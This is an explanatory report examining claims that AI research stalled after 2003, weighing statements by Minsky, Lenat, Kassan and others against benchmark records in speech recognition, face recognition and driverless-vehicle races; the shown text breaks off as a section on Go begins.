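# Did AI research stall after 2003? The claim, the evidence and the lessons for forecasting

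## What was said about AI's progress after 2003, and by whom

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to make machines do what people need intelligence to do. The field took its name and first programme from a 1956 summer conference at Dartmouth College, whose organisers wanted machines that could use language, form concepts, solve problems and improve themselves. About half a century later, several prominent researchers and writers said the field had stopped advancing. The most quoted was Marvin Minsky, one of the Dartmouth organisers and a founder of the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who said in 2003 that AI had been "brain-dead since the 1970s". Other critics said progress was delayed or had reached a dead end. Colleagues answered that AI worked so well in so many places that people no longer noticed it.

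The two sides were often talking about different things. Some critics meant that hardly anyone was still trying to build a thinking machine, and others meant that the available methods could never produce one. Defenders who pointed to a program that booked airline tickets by telephone did not answer either complaint.

### The field around 2003

Early AI programs worked mostly with symbols and hand-written rules. Hayes (2012), in *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence*, recalls an ambitious agenda (reason, creativity, the capacity to learn) and promising early results. By the 1980s the successful product of this tradition was the expert system, which combined rules about one subject with an "inference engine" that drew conclusions from them. Swaine (2007), in *AI*, a survey of the field for a programmers' magazine, gives the example of MYCIN, a medical program of the mid-1970s. A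 doctor answered its questions about a patient, and it suggested a diagnosis and a treatment. In several areas of disease its advice compared well with specialists' advice. Such programs had trouble at the limits of their subject. Larry Yaeger of Indiana University told Swaine that the best diagnostic software "won't have a clue" if a patient describes symptoms as drops rather than drips.

By 2003 much research had moved to statistical machine learning, in which a program estimates the probabilities or other numbers it needs from a large number of examples, instead of following rules that a programmer wrote about the subject. One kind of learning program is the neural network, which consists of many simple connected units and learns the strengths of their connections from examples. Minsky built a learning machine of this kind as a student. In 1969 he and Seymour Papert published an analysis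 of the simplest networks that, according to Swaine, largely ended work on neural networks until the 1980s.

Accounts from the 2000s don't clearly support the common memory that neural networks were out of favour early in the decade. In Kruglinski's (2007) *Discover Interview*, Minsky guessed that 20,000 or 30,000 people were working on neural networks and another 40,000 or 50,000 on statistical prediction. Swaine judged in the same year that the balance had shifted from symbolic approaches towards neural networks.

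The field had also been through two AI winters, periods of reduced funding and interest. The first ran from about 1974 to 1980, and the second began in 1987 and lasted through most of the 1990s. According to Wikipedia's article *AI winter*, the term goes back to a public debate at the 1984 meeting of the American AI association. It described a chain reaction in which pessimism spreads from researchers to the press, funders make severe cuts, and serious research ends. Two leading researchers, Minsky and Roger Schank, gave warnings at that meeting. In 1987 the market for Lisp machines, specialised computers for AI programs, collapsed, and in 1988 the Strategic Computing Initiative, an American military programme, cancelled its new spending on AI. When Minsky attacked the field in 2003, he had been worrying about it in public for almost twenty years.

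Researchers in the statistical style liked to measure their systems with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems with a scoring rule that let people compare systems over time. They reported their system's score next to that of a baseline, an older or simpler system, and claimed the difference as an improvement. Minsky distrusted this habit. He told Discover that researchers announce that a machine reads handwritten characters with 79 percent reliability, and "they don't tell us what didn't work".

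### Minsky's complaint

Minsky made the "brain-dead" remark in a speech at Boston University, and Wired News reported it in May 2003. According to the Kurzweil Library's *AI Founder Blasts Modern Research* (2003), a digest of that report, he accused researchers of giving up on a fully autonomous, thinking machine. He said the worst fad was "these stupid little robots", because graduate students spent three years soldering and repairing them instead of making them smart.

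He was unhappy with the coverage. On 14 May he posted his own account of what he had told the reporter in an online discussion, which rick++ (2003) had opened under the title *"father" of A.I. bashes kids*. His argument there is much better than the headline, and more generous. He wrote that early AI had led to many successful projects and that by the 1980s expert systems were "widely productive and popular", which does not fit well with the claim that the field died in the 1970s. But he said that each new kind of problem needed an almost entirely new program, because none of the programs had commonsense knowledge, the ordinary facts that let a person cope with something unfamiliar. He added that the programs could not examine their own performance and change how they worked.

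Minsky thought only one major researcher, Douglas Lenat, had tried to fill the first of these gaps. Lenat's project, Cyc, had people type everyday knowledge into a computer piece by piece, but Minsky said it could not yet compete with a child of two or three. In his view, everyone else had tried to avoid the problem. Some built "baby machines" that were supposed to learn from experience, and he said these failed because they started with inadequate schemes for learning: "You cannot teach algebra to a cat." He said neural networks and programs that imitate evolution had both solved interesting problems without reaching a high intellectual level. He thought logic-based systems were too precise to reason by analogy, which he considered central to human thinking. Robot builders, he said, had hoped to move from simple jobs to hard ones but had stayed with the simple ones, wasting students' time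 on loose connections and worn joints.

Unmesh Kurup, replying in rick++'s thread, criticized two parts of Minsky's argument. The first was the idea that commonsense knowledge is a store of facts. Cyc held many thousands of facts, but a person who lacked one of them, or perhaps half, would still be a person, so Kurup argued that common sense had to include some ability to use and extend what one knows. The second was Minsky's contempt for robots. Evolution produced limbs before brains, so the route Minsky dismissed is known to have worked at least once. However, neither point shows that work on robots in 2003 was making progress, and Minsky mainly claimed that it was not.

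Minsky went on making the case for eight years, with shifts of emphasis. In 2007 an interviewer for Discover suggested to him that AI "went bust" in the 1980s. He disagreed, saying that the field had run "out of high-level thinkers". He said everyone was now pushing some logical, genetic, statistical or neural method, and none of these was making much progress because they were all fairly simple. At a colloquium that December he spoke about why AI research, "at least from the outside, seems to have gotten stuck". The text he published from the talk (Minsky 2008) gives examples of earlier progress. In 1961 James Slagle, a student, wrote a program that did calculus problems nearly as well as a good MIT freshman. Three years later Daniel Bobrow wrote one that solved algebra problems stated in English. Each program did a kind of thing that no machine had done before, and by that standard a speech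 recogniser that makes fewer errors than last year's hardly counts as progress.

The most systematic version of the claim is in Minsky's *2001 is Past, but where is Hal?*, the notes for a talk in April 2008. He named a defect in each of eight approaches, writing for example that rule-based systems do not scale up well, neural networks do not support reflective thought, and statistical methods do not support good abstractions. He allowed that each approach works well on some types of problem, and that many programs surpassed people at specialised jobs. But he wrote that no program could tell a dog from a cat, recognise the objects in an ordinary room or answer questions that a four-year-old can answer.

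Minsky had his own approach to promote, which matters when weighing his criticism. His book *The Emotion Machine* describes a program that switches between many ways of thinking, and he told Discover that with five good programmers he could probably build it in three to five years. Funding agencies would not pay for it. That does not make his diagnosis wrong, but someone who believes a small team could build human-level AI in a few years will naturally see a field of many thousands of people as making no progress.

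### Lenat, Kassan and the dead end

On 27 March 2006, Lenat gave a talk at Stanford called "Whatever Happened to AI?", which *AI Magazine* printed in 2008 as *The Voice of the Turtle*. He describes the talk, given to current and former AI researchers, as light-hearted and sometimes bittersweet, and asks readers not to treat the text as a scholarly article. After some complaints about the Turing test (Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether its conversation can pass for a person's), he lists ten factors that had "retarded progress in our field" and delayed a "true strong AI", meaning a machine with general intelligence like a person's. Lenat is describing a delay, though critics sometimes cite him alongside Minsky as a witness that AI had stopped. In 2006 he had been working on Cyc for more than twenty years.

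Peter Kassan, a computer scientist, went much further in *Skeptic* magazine in the same year. His article, *A.I. Gone Awry*, found "nothing but promises and failures" after more than fifty years of AI research. He called the search for human-level AI, a machine with a person's general abilities, a "degenerating research program". The phrase comes from the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who used it for a line of research that keeps adjusting its theories after the fact and no longer predicts anything new. Kassan compared AI with aviation, noting that fifty years after the Wright brothers, aircraft had fought in two world wars and broken the sound barrier.

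Cyc was Kassan's strongest example. Lenat had forecast that by 1994 it would hold 30 to 50 percent of "consensus reality" and would extend itself by reading, and that by 2001 it would have human-level breadth and depth of knowledge. In 2002 the project's website still described him as "on the threshold of success". Lenat's former chief collaborator, R. V. Guha, had said in 1995 that people generally viewed Cyc as a failed project. Minsky had exempted only Cyc from his criticism, so although he and Kassan both thought that AI was doing badly, they would have disagreed about what to fund.

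Kassan argued that neural networks were tiny compared with the brain. A typical one had at most 64 input units, about as many in the middle and up to 256 output units, while the human cortex has 30 billion neurons and about a thousand trillion connections. He estimated that a simulation with one line of code for each connection would be 25 million times larger than Microsoft Windows and contain some 20 trillion errors. He said faster computers would not help because "there aren't any programs" for them to run.

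Kassan's arithmetic contains a mistake. Three fully connected layers of 64 units, with links among the output units, have roughly 12,000 connections, not the 17 million he gives. This doesn't hurt his case, since the correct figure makes the networks of the day look even smaller. The line-of-code assumption is a more serious problem, because nobody writes a neural network's connections by hand. A short program adjusts them from examples, and they are stored in memory as numbers. Kassan saw that the program might be simple and all the complexity might lie in the data, but he dismissed the distinction as unimportant, even though his estimate of the errors depends entirely on it.

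People inside the field gave milder verdicts. Asked what he had changed his mind about, Schank (2008) wrote in *AI?* that he no longer expected machines as smart as people in his lifetime, since "we are barely closer" than in the 1970s and 1980s. He added that he had not soured on AI. Terry Winograd, who in 1970 had written a celebrated program for commanding a robot in plain English, told Swaine in 2007 that the symbolic approach "has turned out to be a dead end". But in the same article he described applied machine learning, from web search to finance, as the most active and productive strand of AI research, though he did not expect it to lead to human-like intelligence.

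### The replies

Techdirt's *Minsky Blasts Modern AI Research* (2003) noted that the researchers Minsky was criticizing said they were a bit insulted, and that nobody seemed very surprised. Martha Pollack, a professor at the University of Michigan and editor of the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, gave the reply that lasted. A poster in rick++'s thread copied it from the end of the Wired story. The story described searching the internet and making airline reservations over the phone as examples of AI that the public took for granted. Once researchers solve a problem, Pollack said, "we come to view it as just another computer system".

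Mind Hacks' *Minsky slams modern AI* (2005) illustrated the same pattern with chess. In the 1960s people said that computers would never win at chess because chess needs intelligence. When computers began to win regularly in the 1980s, people changed their minds about whether it does. Minsky himself described this effect to Edge, an online magazine of science and ideas. He said that a "receding horizon" plagues AI researchers, because some more practical profession absorbs each problem once they have solved it.

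Pollack's remark explains why a field might look stagnant to outsiders while it was doing well, and it is a good reason to trust records over impressions. It is a weaker reply to Minsky, who had written of expert systems and pattern recognisers that "such programs are all around us". He and Pollack agreed about what the programs did but disagreed about whether a collection of separate successes amounts to progress towards a machine that can handle problems its makers did not foresee. David Longley, who had quoted the remark in a post, concluded instead that the solved tasks had never been intelligent, only learned behaviour that engineers had now written down.

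Rodney Brooks, an MIT roboticist and so a likely target of the remark about little robots, had made Pollack's argument more bluntly in 2002. Wikipedia's *AI winter* quotes him as saying there was a "stupid myth out there that AI has failed", when "AI is around you every second of the day". In 2007 he told Swaine that AI had reached a new threshold because of the mass of data on the web that programs could mine and the immense computing power of ordinary PCs, neither of which had come from a new theory of mind. Brooks still thought it a great challenge to make such systems as flexible as a two-year-old, which is almost word for word what Minsky said about Cyc. Patrick Winston, who had directed MIT's AI laboratory for 25 years, told Swaine that AI had become "more important as it has become less conspicuous".

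### When the halt was supposed to have begun

Winston sounded less cheerful four years later, at MIT's 150th-anniversary symposium in May 2011. Scientific American reported that the theme was "Whatever happened to AI?". In the transcript, MIT's *Brains, Minds and Machines*, Winston offers to simulate Minsky's assessment of the past twenty years of progress and then, apparently after a silence, announces that the simulation is over. He himself thought that many people would dispute that there had been no progress, but that nobody would dispute that there could have been more. The Kurzweil Library's *Unthinking Machines* (2011), a digest of a magazine report on the event, recast this as Winston explaining "the stagnation". Minsky, on the same panel, asked why there were no robots to send into the damaged Japanese nuclear reactors, and answered that robotics had made a lot of progress in the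 1960s and 1970s and "then something went wrong".

The critics gave quite different dates.

| Speaker | Year of the statement | When the trouble began | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minsky, as The Kurzweil Library quotes him | 2003 | The 1970s | Researchers gave up on thinking machines |
| Kassan | 2006 | No turning point: failure throughout | The goal is out of reach |
| Minsky, talk notes | 2008 | Around 1980 | Most researchers each followed a single method |
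| Schank | 2008 | No date: little gain since the 1970s and 1980s | Smart machines proved harder than he had expected |
| Minsky at MIT | 2011 | After the 1970s, in robotics | Students stopped trying to make robots smarter |
| Winston at MIT | 2011 | The 1980s | Commercial distraction, short-term funding after the Cold War, and conferences and jobs tied to single methods |

People who passed on Minsky's 2003 remark changed the date further. The summary by rick++ dated the wrong turn to 15 years earlier, in the late 1980s, and according to Mind Hacks, Minsky condemned the last 30 years. The complaint also predated 2003. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence tragedies* describes a 1996 paper, "Why AI Failed", by Push Singh, a young researcher working under Minsky. Singh wanted a return to the integrated approach of the early years.

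Nobody in this group said that AI as a whole stopped progressing in 2003 or in the mid-2000s, and no other researcher or writer of note seems to have said it. Minsky made the quoted remark in 2003, but he dated the decline to a generation earlier. A flat record after 2003 would therefore fit his claim without confirming it. A steep rise would be harder to reconcile with his view, since he was still describing the same paralysis in 2011.

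### Four claims under one word

The main claim in Minsky's 2003 speech and Singh's paper was that work on general intelligence, the ability to deal with many kinds of problem, including unfamiliar ones, had stopped. Taken literally, this was false. Lenat was working on Cyc, and Kassan's article opens with the inventor Jeff Hawkins founding a company in 2005 to reach human-level AI by copying the brain. Minsky himself said in 2007 that several thousand people were trying to get logical systems to do commonsense thinking. A weaker claim, that most of the field had settled for less, is more plausible. MIT News wrote in 2011 that researchers had "trimmed their sails", and that "AI" now usually meant technology of the sort that helps a camera focus. The relevant evidence for this weaker claim is what researchers chose to work on and how far they thought that work had brought them.

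*Scores on particular tasks had flattened.* This report calls that a plateau, meaning a stretch of years in which a measure of performance shows little or no improvement. Neither Minsky nor Kassan based his case on one. The claim came from people who watched single tasks, such as the writer Robert Fortner on speech recognition and some specialists in document search. It is the easiest of the four claims to check, using benchmarks and fair baselines. But at the MIT symposium, the linguist Noam Chomsky raised a difficulty that applies to any such check. He said that someone who filmed enough bees and ran enough statistics could predict a swarm better than a bee scientist can, but would have explained nothing. For Chomsky, a rising score on a language task did not prove scientific progress.

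*Research activity had shrunk.* Minsky came closest to saying this in November 2010, in NOVA's *Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*. He said that the great industrial laboratories had gone, that professors were living longer and not retiring, that almost none of his students since the 1970s had found professorships, and that basic research was "sort of dying out". This is hard to reconcile with his other remarks. In 2003 he had described robot building as an epidemic in almost every university, and his 2007 guesses add up to at least 60,000 people working on neural networks and statistical prediction. Perhaps he meant that the kind of research he valued had shrunk. Counts of papers, money and computing power can test whether AI research as a whole shrank, but not whether that kind did.

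*The methods in use could go no further.* Kassan believed this about every branch of AI, Winograd about symbolic methods, and Minsky about each method used alone. Unlike the other three claims, this one is a forecast, so it can be wrong even if every complaint about the present is right. Minsky wrote in his 2008 notes that no program could tell a dog from a cat, describing the programs of the day. But when he told Discover that a neural network "can't do logical reasoning", he was making a claim about what the method could ever do. Neural networks have since learned to tell dogs from cats and to do logical reasoning.

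## Test scores in speech recognition

The period's most precise complaint about flat scores concerned speech recognition, which converts spoken words into text. In *Rest in Peas*, Fortner (2010) wrote that accuracy "flat-lined in 2001" at about 80 percent, while people can reach 98 percent. He said that more data and computing power had made no difference, and that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had found the situation unchanged in 2006. In his account, DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, moved its money elsewhere after accuracy levelled off. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which ran the official tests, then stopped testing conversational speech after 2002.

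Fortner was also making a forecast. He thought that the sound of speech carries too little information for reliable recognition, however much text a program has analysed, and that the approach of the previous two decades had therefore "hit a dead end". Recognisers would need something closer to human understanding before they could do much better. The programmer Jeff Atwood repeated the 80 percent figure on his popular blog, in Coding Horror's *Whatever Happened to Voice Recognition?*

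### What the 80 percent measured

Researchers usually report a word error rate, which is the number of words a recogniser substitutes, drops or inserts, divided by the number of words spoken. Language Log's *Dramatic reading of ASR voicemail transcription* includes a dictated note of eleven words with one of them wrong, an error rate of 9 percent. In an example of Atwood's, YouTube's automatic captions turned "Light exerts force on matter" into "like the search for some matter". The captions got four of the five spoken words wrong and added an extra one, which makes five errors in five words, or 100 percent, even though "matter" was right.

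Fortner credited his chart to NIST, and his 80 percent fits NIST's results for telephone conversations. In the March 2000 test of English calls, the best single system substituted 15.2 percent of the words, dropped 7.7 percent and inserted 2.5 percent, for an error rate of 25.4 percent (NIST, 2000). Machines already did much better on other kinds of speech. *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1998) reports a lowest error rate of 13.5 percent for news broadcasts, down from 16.2 percent the year before.

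People who worked on speech objected mainly that Fortner treated all these tasks as one. In a reply copied into *Rest in Peas* (kmaclean, 2010), a forum post of 3 May, Jeff Foley of Nuance, maker of the Dragon dictation program, said that any discussion of accuracy was useless without a definition of the task, and that dictation by one known speaker into a close microphone was well over 80 percent accurate. Roberto Pieraccini, chief technology officer of a company that built telephone voice systems, made the same point in Speech Technology's *Why We Don't Have HAL 9000...Yet* and said that tuned commercial systems averaged accuracy in the 90s. The linguist Mark Liberman had been arguing against the popular stereotype of useless recognisers rather than against Fortner. In Language Log's *ASR Elevator* (2010), he reports that when he played his phone a comedy sketch about a lift that cannot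 understand Scottish accents, it transcribed all nine renditions of "eleven" correctly.

These replies refute Fortner's opening sentence, which is about computer speech recognition in general, but they are much weaker against his claim about conversation. Foley acknowledged that other technologies were "still tackling this task", and Pieraccini hoped that "some smart kid from a university somewhere" would find a smarter method.

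Fortner's figure for people was also too high for this kind of speech. Liberman wrote in *You can help improve ASR* (Language Log, 2011) that two human transcripts of the same recording typically differ in 1 to 10 percent of their words. Speech researchers often cited a human error rate of 4 percent on telephone conversation, but that number came from a personal communication whose basis nobody could trace.

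### How a recogniser of 2003 worked

A recogniser of that time combined two statistical models with a search, as Liberman explains in Language Log's *High-entropy speech recognition, automatic and otherwise*, from January 2013. Given a recording S, the program searches for the text H with the highest probability, P(H|S). By Bayes' theorem, this is the text that maximises P(S|H) × P(H). The acoustic model estimates P(S|H), how likely these sounds would be if the speaker had said H. The language model estimates P(H), how likely anyone is to say H, without using the recording.

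*Advances in Speech Transcription at IBM under the DARPA EARS Program* (Chen, Kingsbury and colleagues, 2006) describes a full-sized example. IBM's system represented about 30,500 words as sequences of speech sounds, drawn from a set of 45, and divided each sound into three successive stages. A hidden Markov model, a standard way to describe a process that moves through stages that can't be observed directly, tracked the order of the stages. A mixture of bell curves described the acoustic measurements each stage tends to produce, and the mixture varied with the neighbouring sounds. The language model came from counts of short word sequences in large collections of text. As the system worked through a recording, it kept only the most promising partial sentences, and at the end it picked the best complete one.

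Accuracy depended surprisingly heavily on the language model. Liberman reports an experiment in which Chin-Hui Lee and his student I-Fan Chen kept the acoustic model fixed and weakened the language model step by step. They tested the program on sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* that used only the 5,000 most common words. The error rate was 5.1 percent when the program predicted each word from the two before it, 7.4 percent when it used only one preceding word, 32.8 percent when it used only the general frequency of each word, and 69.2 percent when it had no language model. Lee concluded that the field had taken a wrong turn and neglected the sounds themselves. Liberman later added that the experiment was a poor way to compare machines with people, because of how such systems weight the acoustic and language models. Still, Lee was a specialist who agreed with Fortner that the standard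 method had a basic flaw.

### The telephone tests from 2000 to 2009

According to NIST's *Benchmark Tests* (2007), one series of telephone tests ran from 1997 to 2001. NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation* lists the next series, which included telephone conversations in 2002, 2003 and 2004, so Fortner was wrong to call 2002 the last year.

Yearly results are hard to compare because NIST used new recordings each time, and some calls are harder than others. DARPA dealt with this in EARS (Effective, Affordable, Reusable Speech-to-Text), a programme that began in 2002. It aimed to cut the error rate on conversational speech by a factor of five within five years, according to Speech Technology's *Whats New in Government sponsored Speech Recognition Research*. *EARS STT Overview* (Woodland, 2004) says the programme measured progress on a fixed set of recordings and withheld the transcripts and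 detailed results from the competing teams. The baseline was the 2002 performance of systems from BBN, one of those teams.

| Year | What NIST tested in English | Word error rate on telephone conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Telephone calls | 25.4% (best single system) |
| 2001 | Telephone calls | About 20%, according to Fortner |
| 2002 | Telephone calls, news, meetings | 27.8% on the fixed test |
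| 2003 | Telephone calls, news | 17.4% on the fixed test; 20.4% on that year's new recordings |
| 2004 | Telephone calls, news, meetings | 13.5% on the fixed test; 15.2% on that year's new recordings |
| 2005 to 2007 | Meetings only | No test |
| 2008 | No test listed | No test |
| 2009 | Meetings only | No test |

The 2001 and 2002 error rates can't be compared, despite the apparent rise, because the recordings differ. On the fixed test, the error rate fell by more than half in two years. Prasad, Matsoukas and colleagues (2005), in *The 2004 BBN/LIMSI 20xRT English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System*, report the 13.5 percent, for a joint system by BBN and the French laboratory LIMSI. The same partners had scored 17.5 percent in 2003, so the improvement does not come from comparing a strong team with a weaker one. The new system also needed far less computing, taking about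 18 minutes to transcribe a minute of speech instead of 480. At IBM, Chen and colleagues also cut the error rate on the 2003 recordings from 20.4 percent, the best score of that year's evaluation, to 16.1 percent.

More data helped, contrary to what Fortner wrote. In 2003 and early 2004 the teams received about 1,900 hours of new recordings, known as the Fisher collection, in which volunteers paired by a telephone service discussed an assigned topic. When BBN added this material to both of its models, the error rate on the 2003 test fell from 24.6 to 21.5 percent. The fixed test also consisted of Fisher calls, but the new data helped on other calls too. Half of the 2003 test came from an older collection, Switchboard, and there the error rate fell by even more, from 28.6 to 24.9 percent. Better methods also helped. At IBM, new ways of training the acoustic model cut the error rate on the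 2003 test from 22.1 to 19.2 percent with the same amount of data.

DARPA stopped funding EARS while the scores were still improving. The programme had yearly targets for telephone speech, and according to Woodland, DARPA planned to continue or cancel it depending on whether the teams met them. They beat the 2003 target of 22.2 percent and the 2004 target of 15.6 percent. The plan then called for 10 percent in 2005 and 5.6 percent in 2007, but according to Chen and colleagues, the programme ran only from 2002 to 2004. DARPA may have doubted that the teams could keep up that pace, and Woodland called the later targets "extremely challenging". In a reply in Speech Technology, Pieraccini gave another reason, that the attacks of September 2001 had changed what the funding agencies wanted. DARPA's next large language programme, GALE, started in 2005 and concentrated on Mandarin and Arabic.

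The line that Fortner saw as flat was still falling when NIST last measured it. NIST did not test telephone conversation again in the next five years, and its tests of meetings, in which several people talk in one room, are no substitute for the missing results.

### Deep networks replace the sound model

Speech recognition may well have reached a real plateau in the years after 2004. In a comment on Liberman's 2013 article, Ciprian Chelba wrote that voice search still had error rates of 15 to 17 percent with a language model built from 250 billion words. This suggests that by then, adding more text was no longer enough to sustain progress.

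The improvement came from a new acoustic model. In 2011 Frank Seide and two colleagues at Microsoft reported on a recogniser that kept the hidden Markov model and the language model but replaced the mixtures of bell curves with a neural network. The network took in a short stretch of sound and estimated the probability of each of more than 9,000 sound stages. It had up to nine layers of units between input and output, an approach now called deep learning. After training on just over 300 hours of telephone calls, the system made errors in 18.5 percent of words on the Fisher half of NIST's 2003 test, compared with 27.4 percent for a similar system that used bell curves. A year later, the same family of methods won a well-known image-recognition contest.

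LIMSI's part of the 2004 system already used a neural network in its language model, and Prasad and colleagues credit it with an improvement of 0.3 to 0.5 points. The deep acoustic models made a much bigger difference. The encyclopedia article *Speech Recognition* says they reduced word errors by 30 percent and that the whole field soon adopted them. It quotes a Microsoft research executive who called this "the most dramatic change in accuracy since 1979".

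But the size of the jump depends on the baseline. In 2004 BBN had reached 17.9 percent on the same Fisher half of the 2003 test, slightly better than the deep network in 2011. BBN used some 2,300 hours of training data and adjusted its models to each speaker, while Seide's group used about an eighth as much data and made no such adjustment. The network was clearly the better method for a given amount of data. But a simple version of the best new method only roughly matched a seven-year-old system, so the record score had probably not improved much between 2004 and 2011.

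### Human parity and the limits of the test

Over the next few years the error rate fell below the level that Fortner considered out of reach. Researchers mostly reported it on the Switchboard half of NIST's test from 2000, which is easier than the full test behind the 25.4 percent figure. DIGIT reported in 2017 that Microsoft had reached 5.1 percent, down from 5.9 percent the year before, and that this put its software on a par with human transcribers. But another research team, whose system had reached 5.5 percent, measured human transcribers independently and found that people might be considerably better than Microsoft's first estimate suggested.

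Awni Hannun, a speech researcher, objected more broadly in *Speech Recognition Is Not Solved* (2017), comparing the parity claim to judging a self-driving car after a test in one town on a sunny day without traffic. The speech test consisted of 40 calls between native speakers of English, with each speaker recorded separately and little background noise. Hannun also pointed out that word error rate counts harmless and disastrous mistakes equally. Dropping "up" from "let's meet up Tuesday" is one error, and so is transcribing "Tuesday" as "today". In *WER we are and WER we think we are* (2020), Szymański, Żelasko and colleagues were similarly sceptical of very low error rates on benchmarks of conversational speech.

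By 2022, faults in the official transcripts and scoring accounted for a large part of the measured error. *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (Faria, Janin and colleagues, 2022) cites 4.3 percent as the best published result, from IBM. It repeats the IBM paper's warning that most of the speakers in the test also appear in the training data, and that the developers had tuned settings on the test itself. Faria's team then had a linguist check the official transcripts. The largest fault came from a script that had expanded every contraction, so that "I'm" counted as two words and one mistake could count twice. With corrected transcripts and more lenient scoring of hesitations and murmurs such as "uh-huh", the same IBM output had an error rate of 2.3 percent.

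Errors in the key and disagreement among listeners set a ceiling on the score that a system can reach in practice. Woodland had foreseen this difficulty in 2004, when he described a proposal to score only the passages where two independent human transcripts agree. With the corrected key, the two most accurate paid transcription services that Faria and colleagues tried had word error rates of 4.3 and 4.8 percent, mostly because people leave out stutters and repetitions. When omissions were not counted as errors, the IBM system still beat both services, but the commercial programs did not. By 2022, then, a research system could transcribe this kind of call more accurately than professional transcribers.

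Speech recognition now works reliably for speakers of mainstream American English, but the remaining failures are spread very unevenly. A comparison of 16 prominent systems released between 2021 and 2025, using eight collections of accented English, found that the disadvantage of minority accents did not shrink steadily over time. In some cases a new generation of software did worse on an accent than the one before, by as much as 65 percentage points. Researchers studying how recognisers handle Newcastle English, a dialect of northern England, want developers to collect speech from such communities and bring in experts on dialect. Average accuracy can rise while accuracy for one group of speakers stays flat, and tests on the Switchboard calls could not have detected this.

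### The same scores on two scales

How flat the error rates look depends on the chart's scale. On an ordinary scale, a fall from 30 to 20 percent is ten times as tall as a fall from 3 to 2 percent. On a logarithmic scale, the two are the same height, because each removes a third of the errors. The NIST chart in *History of DARPA speech recognition benchmark* uses a logarithmic scale, with 100, 10 and 1 percent equally spaced. The last column of the table below gives the height of each fall on such a chart, with the distance from 10 to 1 percent as one unit. The rows come from different recordings, so only the falls within each row are meaningful.

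| Change in word error rate | Fall on an ordinary scale | Fall on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 to 1995, from about 90% to 50% (figures from Fortner) | 40 points | 0.26 |
| 2002 to 2004, from 27.8% to 13.5% | 14.3 points | 0.31 |
| 2011, bell curves to deep network, from 27.4% to 18.5% | 8.9 points | 0.17 |
| 2016 to 2022, from 5.9% to 4.3% | 1.6 points | 0.14 |
| 2022, corrected key and scoring, from 4.3% to 2.3% | 2.0 points | 0.27 |

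On an ordinary scale, these figures drop steeply in the early 1990s, more gently after 2002 and hardly at all after 2016. On a logarithmic scale, the largest of the five drops comes in the years when Fortner saw a flat line.

The logarithmic chart can also mislead, as the last row shows. Changes to the answer key and the scoring rules look like a bigger advance than deep networks, though the recogniser had not changed. When scores are close to the maximum, a logarithmic scale magnifies faults in the test. An ordinary scale is better for someone who has to correct the transcripts by hand, because it shows how many wrong words are left. The logarithmic scale is usually fairer for judging whether research has slowed, provided that the errors counted are real.

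### How much of Fortner's claim held

Fortner was right that in 2010 machines were still far worse than people at transcribing conversation, and to suspect that the standard method was nearing its limits. His date was wrong by at least three years. If there was a plateau, it ran from about 2004 to 2011, and the evidence for it is thin because the official tests had stopped. He also had the order of events backwards, since DARPA ended its programme after two years of rapid improvement.

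His forecast failed within about a year. Another statistical model trained on recorded speech ended the plateau in test scores, without the theory of human understanding that he had thought necessary.

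## Test scores in vision, driving and game playing

Most tasks with good records, other than speech, kept improving, which is evidence against a general stall in AI research. Between 2002 and 2010, programs became far better at recognising faces, driving without a person at the wheel and playing the board game Go. Progress in recognising objects in photographs slowed, but only from about 2010, and it picked up again in 2012.

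### Faces

NIST, the agency that ran the speech tests, also tested programs that compare two photographs and decide whether they show the same person. Such a program can reject a true match or accept a false one, and its makers can reduce one kind of error by allowing more of the other. NIST therefore fixed the rate of false acceptances at one in a thousand and compared programs by how often they rejected a true match.

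The best evidence comes from a set of visa photographs that NIST used three times to test face recognition programs. *Multiple-Biometric Evaluation (MBE) 2010* (Grother, Quinn and Phillips, 2011) reports that the best program wrongly rejected 20 percent of true matches in 2002, 2.6 percent in 2006 and 0.3 percent in 2010. Better cameras cannot explain the fall, because every test used the same photographs, taken from about 1996 to 2001. NIST tested finished software from companies and universities, so its results show how much the programs improved but not which ideas were responsible.

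Progress had been slower before 2002. *Industry faces up to NIST challenge for better biometrics* (Jackson, 2007) gives false rejection rates of 79 percent in 1993 and 54 percent in 1997. The error rate fell to a quarter of its 1993 level by 2002, then to less than a sixtieth of its 2002 level by 2010. The comparison is rough because the earlier tests used different pictures, but it suggests that progress sped up rather than stalled.

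These figures describe good programs working under good conditions. In 2002, face recognition worked only about half as well outdoors as indoors, according to a summary of NIST's findings on Cover Pages. Live Science's *Feds* reported that the best programs' false rejection rate had dropped from 20 percent to 1 percent by 2006, but that some of the 13 groups in the 2006 test did no better than the 2002 results. The 1 percent rate is lower than the 2.6 percent on the old visa photographs, probably because the 2006 test also included new, high-resolution pictures.

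### Driving

DARPA, which had paid for the EARS speech programme, held its first race for driverless vehicles in the Mojave Desert on 13 March 2004. Fifteen vehicles set off on a 142-mile course, and none finished. The best covered 7.5 miles, about 5 percent of the distance (DARPA, 2014). The next day, the agency announced a second race. In the autumn of 2005, five vehicles completed a 132-mile desert course, and Stanford University's Stanley won in 6 hours and 53 minutes.

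The third race, in November 2007, took place on a disused air force base laid out as a town. Vehicles had to merge, overtake, park and cross junctions among other moving cars while obeying traffic rules. DARPA received 89 applications and invited 35 teams to a qualifying round. Eleven teams reached the final and six finished. Carnegie Mellon's car came first, in just over four hours.

DARPA changed the course each time, so these races are not a strict benchmark. The 2005 course may have been easier than the first, but that could hardly explain the whole increase from 7.5 miles to 132. DARPA credits the community of engineers, students, off-road racers and hobbyists that formed around the first race, more than any single technique. The results are also hard to reconcile with Minsky's remark in 2011 that something had gone wrong in robotics after the 1970s. He had a better case about robots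 for damaged nuclear reactors, since DARPA was still running a contest to develop disaster robots in 2014.

### Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory. As amateurs improve, they move down through the numbered kyu ranks to 1 kyu, then up from 1 dan. A difference of one rank is worth about one handicap stone, an extra stone that the weaker player places before the game starts.

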